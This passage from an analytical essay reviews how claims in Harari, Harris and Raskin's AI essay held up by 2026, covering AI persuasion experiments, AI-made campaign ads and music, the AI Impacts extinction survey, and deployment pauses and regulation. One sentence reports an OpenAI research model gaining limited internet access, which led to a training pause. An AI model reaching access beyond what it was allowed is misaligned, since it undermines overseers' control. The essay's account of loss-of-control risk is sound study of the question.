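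Changing an opinion is also different from getting someone to act. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to consider signing real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. A conversation with AI made people 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in one experiment and 19.7 points in another. Filling the conversation with facts worked well for changing opinions but was the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

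This is the best evidence so far for the essay's claim that AI could direct what people do. Signing a petition is still a much smaller act than the one in the essay's example, in which AI makes humans "pull the trigger" by telling them the right story. It takes a name, an email address and a minute or two, and most of the extra signatures seem to have come from people who needed only a push. A push could matter in an election, though, because campaigns also have to get their own supporters to vote.

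### The 2028 election

The essay's forecast that the 2028 US presidential race "might no longer be run by humans" has some support if it refers to who makes the adverts. Nieman Lab's "Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads" (November 2026) reports that spending on such adverts in the 2026 midterms was over 3,000 times the 2024 figure. About 90% of the adverts came from Republican-affiliated groups. Some used AI in place of stock footage, while others were deepfakes, including a fabricated monologue by a Senate candidate in Texas, according to Fortune's "Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads" (October 2026).

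In these examples, AI made the pictures and people decided whom to attack and how much to spend. This is a large change in production, but humans were still in charge of the races. Giansiracusa had answered the forecast with "Nope" and added that Barack Obama's campaign was already using data and algorithms in 2008, and the midterms fit his view better than the essay's.

The reason given in the talk for the forecast was that the side with more computing power would win. The persuasion experiments make this less likely. Ten times more computing power made models only 1.6 points more persuasive, and a small model matched a version of GPT-4o after extra training. If both parties can use a persuasive model, much of the advantage may cancel out, unless the company that supplies the models favours one side. In 2026 Harari still pointed to 2028, but less specifically. According to El Mostrador's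 *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he told the editor of The Economist that by then "we might have crossed some critical thresholds".

### AI-made culture and attachment to chatbots

The essay also predicted a "flood of new cultural artifacts", which even Giansiracusa found plausible. That flood has arrived in music. The streaming service Deezer reported in "AI music toggle lets users filter content" (October 2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, more than half of all uploads on its busiest days. But these tracks accounted for 1–3% of streams, and in 2025 up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent.

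So AI can produce much of a culture's output without producing much of what people listen to. Listeners' taste may not be the only reason, because Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its recommendations. A service that promoted them might well find that people played them more. Curation AI, which the essay treats as the weaker threat, still strongly affects whether anyone hears what the newer creation AI makes.

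The claim about intimacy has stood up better. Many users had grown attached to GPT-4o without anyone manipulating them into it, and when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many objected that the company restored the old model for paying customers within days. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that some people seemed more attached to particular models than to earlier kinds of technology.

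It is less clear whether such attachment gives a chatbot power over someone's opinions. In the experiment with professional fundraisers, people rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to than the humans. Those who talked to AI also gave about 21p more of a £1 bonus to charity than a control group did, while those who talked to a fundraiser gave about 7p more. But the donors were talking to a stranger for about ten minutes. Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages can be unusually effective within an existing relationship. If this applies to a chatbot that someone has confided in for a year, the experiments could understate the danger the essay feared most, that a chatbot could persuade people who love it.

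### Alien intelligence or cultural technology

Near the end of the essay, Harari, Harris and Raskin write that "We have summoned an alien intelligence". Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, reject this way of thinking. They compare language models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price compresses what thousands of buyers and sellers know into one number, and a language model does something similar with text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with the thousands of people who wrote application letters before, and with the workers who rated the model's answers.

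AI can still be dangerous on this view, even though it is not alien. Farrell and colleagues point out that print helped to bring about the French Revolution, and they worry that language models could make culture more uniform or let their owners take most of the profit. Their view also fits the persuasion experiments well. The chatbots argued for a policy or a candidate because researchers had told them to, and they persuaded people largely by delivering a lot of information that came from humans very quickly.

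It fits less well with the way companies now use language models, as agents that carry out long tasks with little supervision. In 2025 Farrell's team wrote that such models "simply sample and generate text and images", which no longer adequately describes what these systems do. Farrell and Shalizi nevertheless repeated the main argument in *AI as Social Technology* (2026), where they call it a category error to see large models as "self-motivated agents in the making". The word "self-motivated" is important here, because a system can plan and act for hours towards a goal that a person gave it.

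Harari has moved in the opposite direction. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, he argued that AI is an agent, not just a tool, because it can learn, decide and create for itself, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026). He also predicted that AI would take over anything made of words, including religion. The Christian Post quotes him as saying, "But if they can think, they are agents". This does not settle the dispute with Farrell's team, since a machine could think well and still have no aims of its own. By October, he was telling the journalists Maria Ressa and Carole Cadwalladr that even fascism was not the worst case, because "Fascism is still human", according to The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026).

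## The call to slow deployment and what followed

Harari and colleagues compared AI to a plane that half its engineers say has a 10% chance of crashing. They took both numbers from a survey of AI researchers, and critics soon checked them against the survey.

### The plane and the survey

*2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) describes a poll by AI Impacts, a small research group that studies the future of AI. In the summer of 2022 the group emailed about 4,271 people who had published at two major machine learning conferences the year before, and 738 replied (17%). AI Impacts chose them for their conference papers, wherever they worked, and Techdirt noted that some were students. Harari, Harris and Raskin call them researchers "behind the leading artificial intelligence companies", which makes them sound like the engineers who built the plane.

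The essay also mixes up two survey questions. The first was how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median answer was 5%. The second was how likely human inability to control AI was to cause this, and the median answer was 10%. The essay gives the 10% figure with the wording of the first question. In the talk, Harris and Raskin had named the right question but mentioned only extinction, not disempowerment.

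AI Impacts repeated the survey in October 2023 and got 2,778 replies. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on both surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025).

| How likely is it that... | Answers, 2022 | Median, 2022 | Answers, 2023 | Gave 10% or more, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause extinction or similar disempowerment? | 149 | 5% | 1,321 | 47% |
| human inability to control AI causes it? | 162 | 10% | 661 | 51% |
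| AI advances cause it within 100 years? | not asked | not asked | 655 | 41% |
| advanced AI turns out "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)"? | 559 | 5% | 2,704 | 38% |

The second question should have had the lower median, because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction. AI Impacts suggested that the discrepancy arose by chance, or because people find a more detailed story more believable; either way, the answers are rough.

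Weiss-Blatt, writing in Techdirt, called the claim false and wanted The New York Times to correct it. She quoted the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who had pointed out that only 81 people gave a probability of 10% or more. Katja Grace, who led the survey, answered this kind of criticism in October 2025 in *FAQ*, a post about the survey's methods. Few people answered each extinction question because the survey showed it to only a random subset of participants. People rarely refused to answer the questions they saw, and in 2023 the average question got an answer from 96% of the people who saw it.

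Grace is right that the small number of respondents matters little. If the 162 people are a random sample of the respondents and half of them give at least 10%, the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 162), or about 8 percentage points. Nonresponse is a much bigger problem. Among everyone AI Impacts contacted, the true share giving at least 10% would be about 9% if all the people who didn't reply would have given less than 10%, and about 91% if they all would have given more. Neither extreme is believable, but a larger sample with the same response rate would hardly narrow the range. Evidence about who didn't reply would help more.

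Grace has some evidence that a committed group of worriers probably did not produce the result. The 2023 invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", so most people could not have known that the survey would ask about extinction. Respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave the same median, 5%, as everyone else. Some sceptics did stay away, though. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the 2023 questions because many took an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

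Harari, Harris and Raskin could have avoided most of this trouble by using a different result. In 2022, AI Impacts asked all participants about the long-run effects of advanced AI, and 48% gave at least a 10% chance of an "extremely bad" outcome, such as human extinction. A quarter gave it no chance. "Nearly half" would have worked almost as well as "half" in the plane comparison. The essay's wording was wrong and deserved a correction, but researchers did have the worry it described.

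That share fell to 38% in 2023, even though the expected date for machines to outperform humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. Grace ran a fourth survey in 2024, but its results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

Giansiracusa's more basic objection was that engineers estimate the risk of a crash from physics and a great deal of data, while the AI figures are "just made-up numbers". Grace cites an experiment that supports him. Karger and colleagues gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The participants' estimates of the risk of extinction fell by nearly six orders of magnitude. Grace replies that nobody else seems to have reproduced this effect, and she accepts that the forecasts are rough. She thinks they mainly refute the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried.

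That seems the right way to read them. A passenger cannot learn from the survey how often such planes crash, because none has flown before. But few people would board a new type of aircraft just because its engineers had no crash data.

Giansiracusa also suspected that AI experts benefit from making AI look powerful. The same suspicion arose in September 2026, when the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), many people took this for either a blunder or marketing, since Anthropic was weeks from a stock market flotation that could value it at $2 trillion. Hubinger does work for a leading AI company, as the essay said of the researchers it cited, so he knows more about the technology and has more to gain from talking about it. That motive is harder to attribute to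 most of the people AI Impacts surveyed, who answered anonymously and had nothing in particular to promote.

### Slower deployment or a pause in training

In the talk, Harris compared the public release of language models to testing nuclear weapons above ground. The essay calls for deploying AI no faster than cultures can safely absorb it, but doesn't explain how to tell when a culture has absorbed it. The closest it comes to specifying a pace is "whatever speed enables us to get this right", which Mollman quotes.

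Few people would object to that. Sam Altman had written in February 2023 that society needed time to understand "how people want to use these tools". But finding this out requires letting people use them. Nobody knows what the tools will do to society, and Harari, Harris and Raskin oppose early release for that reason, but someone who shares Altman's view can favour it for the same reason. Which position is better depends largely on how quickly society becomes entangled with the tools.

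In March 2023, Harari and Harris also signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute that called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The pause would have left ChatGPT and GPT-4 on the market, whereas slower deployment would have held products back while laboratories went on building stronger models. A person can consistently want both, but they address different risks. A training pause does little about a chatbot already on a child's phone, while a model can be dangerous inside the laboratory even if its deployment is slowed.

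Other critics wanted less discussion of the distant future. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part in the 2023 survey and regretted it, told Scientific American that vague talk of extinction was a "smokescreen" for urgent problems. Weiss-Blatt listed deepfakes, bias and cybersecurity among the problems that deserved attention instead. This criticism of the essay's first paragraph is fair, but it is weaker against the essay's call to slow deployment, because a company that had to test a chatbot before release could also test it for bias.

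The survey would have supported more ordinary concerns. In 2023, 86% of respondents thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 79% thought the same of AI manipulating public opinion. But they disagreed about slowing down. Asked which rate of AI progress would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower rate, 27% the current rate and 39% a faster one. The question was about progress in general, so it doesn't directly measure support for slower deployment. Still, the essay used these researchers' fears to argue for a policy that many of them might not have wanted.

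### Testing AI like a drug

The comparison with drug testing is the essay's most practical argument, and even Giansiracusa wrote "Amen to this!!"

A drug trial has a fairly narrow purpose, to test whether a medicine helps people with a certain illness more than it harms them. The maker has to produce the evidence and cannot sell the drug until a regulator has examined that evidence and agreed. Much of this could work for AI. Raskin took the screenshots for his Snapchat demonstration on the day of the talk, so the company could have found the same fault before release, and a regulator could have told it to wait.

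The comparison with drugs works less well for the essay's larger fears. A drug trial compares people who take the drug with people who don't. If AI changes a country's politics, it changes them for both groups. The same problem limited the experiments on social media feeds. A trial with a few thousand users might show that a chatbot persuades people or makes them lonely, but not what happens when a billion people use it. A drug also stays the same after approval, whereas companies keep changing their models, so a regulator would have to decide which changes need a new trial. Unlike a drug, a model can't be recalled once people have downloaded it.

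Testing could catch many specific faults, but it could not prove that a culture is ready for AI. A regulator that required such proof might never approve anything.

### The objection about China

The essay's only answer to the worry about losing to China is that reckless deployment would weaken democracy and so make the West lose. In the talk, Harris and Raskin had also said that the Chinese government considered language models unsafe because it could not control their output, and was not releasing them to its own population. They added that China tended to follow American research, with help from models that American companies had made available. Raskin's example was a Facebook model meant for researchers, which had leaked within days. They concluded that slower release would slow China too, and that American laboratories could keep their lead by continuing their research in private.

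These further answers are less convincing now that Chinese companies release strong models that anyone can download and American businesses use them. The Republican chairs of two US House committees described this in a report of 20 November 2026, according to The Record's "US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen" (November 2026). They named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor, and said companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customise and good. The chairs called this a security risk and wanted to keep the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

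In 2023 Raskin worried that American models would leak to China, but by 2026 Americans could download Chinese models for free. If only American companies held back their products, some customers could switch to Chinese ones, so a rule to slow deployment would now have to cover foreign models too. American companies still have the strongest models, which fits Harris's view that research can preserve a lead, but they kept that lead while deploying quickly. The answer about China that stayed in the essay concerns whether democracies hold together, which neither side's market share can test.

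Camille Carlton, the Center for Humane Technology's policy director, gave a simpler reply on its podcast episode *Here's Our Roadmap to a Better AI Future*. She said most state AI bills concern things like chatbots, and asked how a chatbot helps America in a race with China. This is a good answer for a rule about companion chatbots for children, but not for one that would delay every new model, since the same model may run a chatbot and write software.

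### What governments and companies did

Deployment did not slow. ChatGPT grew from 100 million weekly users in 2023 to more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's "ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman" (October 2025). OpenAI's "DevDay 2026 Recap" (September 2026) put the company's total at 1.2 billion. The essay's phrase about "the lives of billions of people" was no longer much of an exaggeration, although using a product weekly is not the same as depending on it.

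Governments did begin to examine models before release. In June 2026 a US executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days early. The order said this was not a licence. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's "The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System" (October 2026) argues that the result is a licensing system in practice.

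This is the closest thing to drug approval so far, because a government examined models and kept some of them off the market. Drug approval is more predictable, though, because a drug company knows what evidence the regulator wants. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its framework, according to The Information's "Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework" (November 2026).

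A formal test may not stop the release of a model that fails it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a proposal to require evaluation by a US government centre before release. The centre could not block a model, and the developer could release it if the centre missed its deadline. A drug company under a similar rule could sell a medicine that had failed its trial.

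The state laws are even further from an approval system, since developers don't need permission to release a model. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes large developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, with a 72-hour deadline for incident reports and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' "New York RAISE Act" (November 2026). These laws resemble the rules that make drug companies report side effects, and they may help regulators learn about harm.

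Two companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI's "Managing frontier AI risk" (November 2026) reports that the company paused training and evaluating its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It had also stopped the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved.

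The training pauses are closer to what the open letter asked for than to what the essay did, though they are far shorter than six months and limited to one company at a time. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in "Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'" (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic's halt to general releases is much closer to what Harris and Raskin asked for, since it holds back products while smaller-scale research continues. But Anthropic will decide for itself when the filters are good enough, and drug approval exists partly because sellers are poor judges of whether their own products are ready.

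Such restraint could make laws more or less likely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, some forecasters took Anthropic's earlier decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that AI already had dangerous capabilities and that governments would soon restrict releases. Others thought voluntary restraint would replace government action.

### The AI Roadmap

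The Center for Humane Technology set out its current position in *The AI Roadmap*, which it presented on its podcast in April 2026. The first of the Roadmap's seven principles calls for independent oversight and rigorous testing, as in aviation and medicine. On its page for *The AI Doc*, a 2026 film about AI, the Center puts the burden of proof on "the builder, not the public", much as Harris had in 2023.

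Other parts of the Roadmap go further than the talk. Harris and Raskin had wanted to leave research alone, but the Roadmap calls for international limits on how companies build AI as well as on how people use it. It also covers jobs, surveillance and the power of a few companies, and returns to the talk's proposal on liability, which the essay had dropped. When the podcast's producer asked for the most important change, Pete Furlong, the Center's senior policy analyst, chose clear accountability. He wants the law to treat AI as a product, so that its maker is responsible for a dangerous design, and he thinks this would reduce the need for detailed regulation.

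Liability is an awkward fit with the essay's warning that waiting for chaos would make it too late to find a remedy, because a lawsuit usually comes after someone has been hurt. The threat of a lawsuit can make a company more careful beforehand, but only if the company expects to lose. Harris said that the social media trial he and Raskin had discussed in 2013 took 13 years to arrive. Cases over chatbots have come much faster. The Center has worked on two that followed the suicides of teenagers, one involving Character.AI and the other ChatGPT. Character.AI argued that its chatbot's words were protected speech, which is why the Center insists on calling AI a product.
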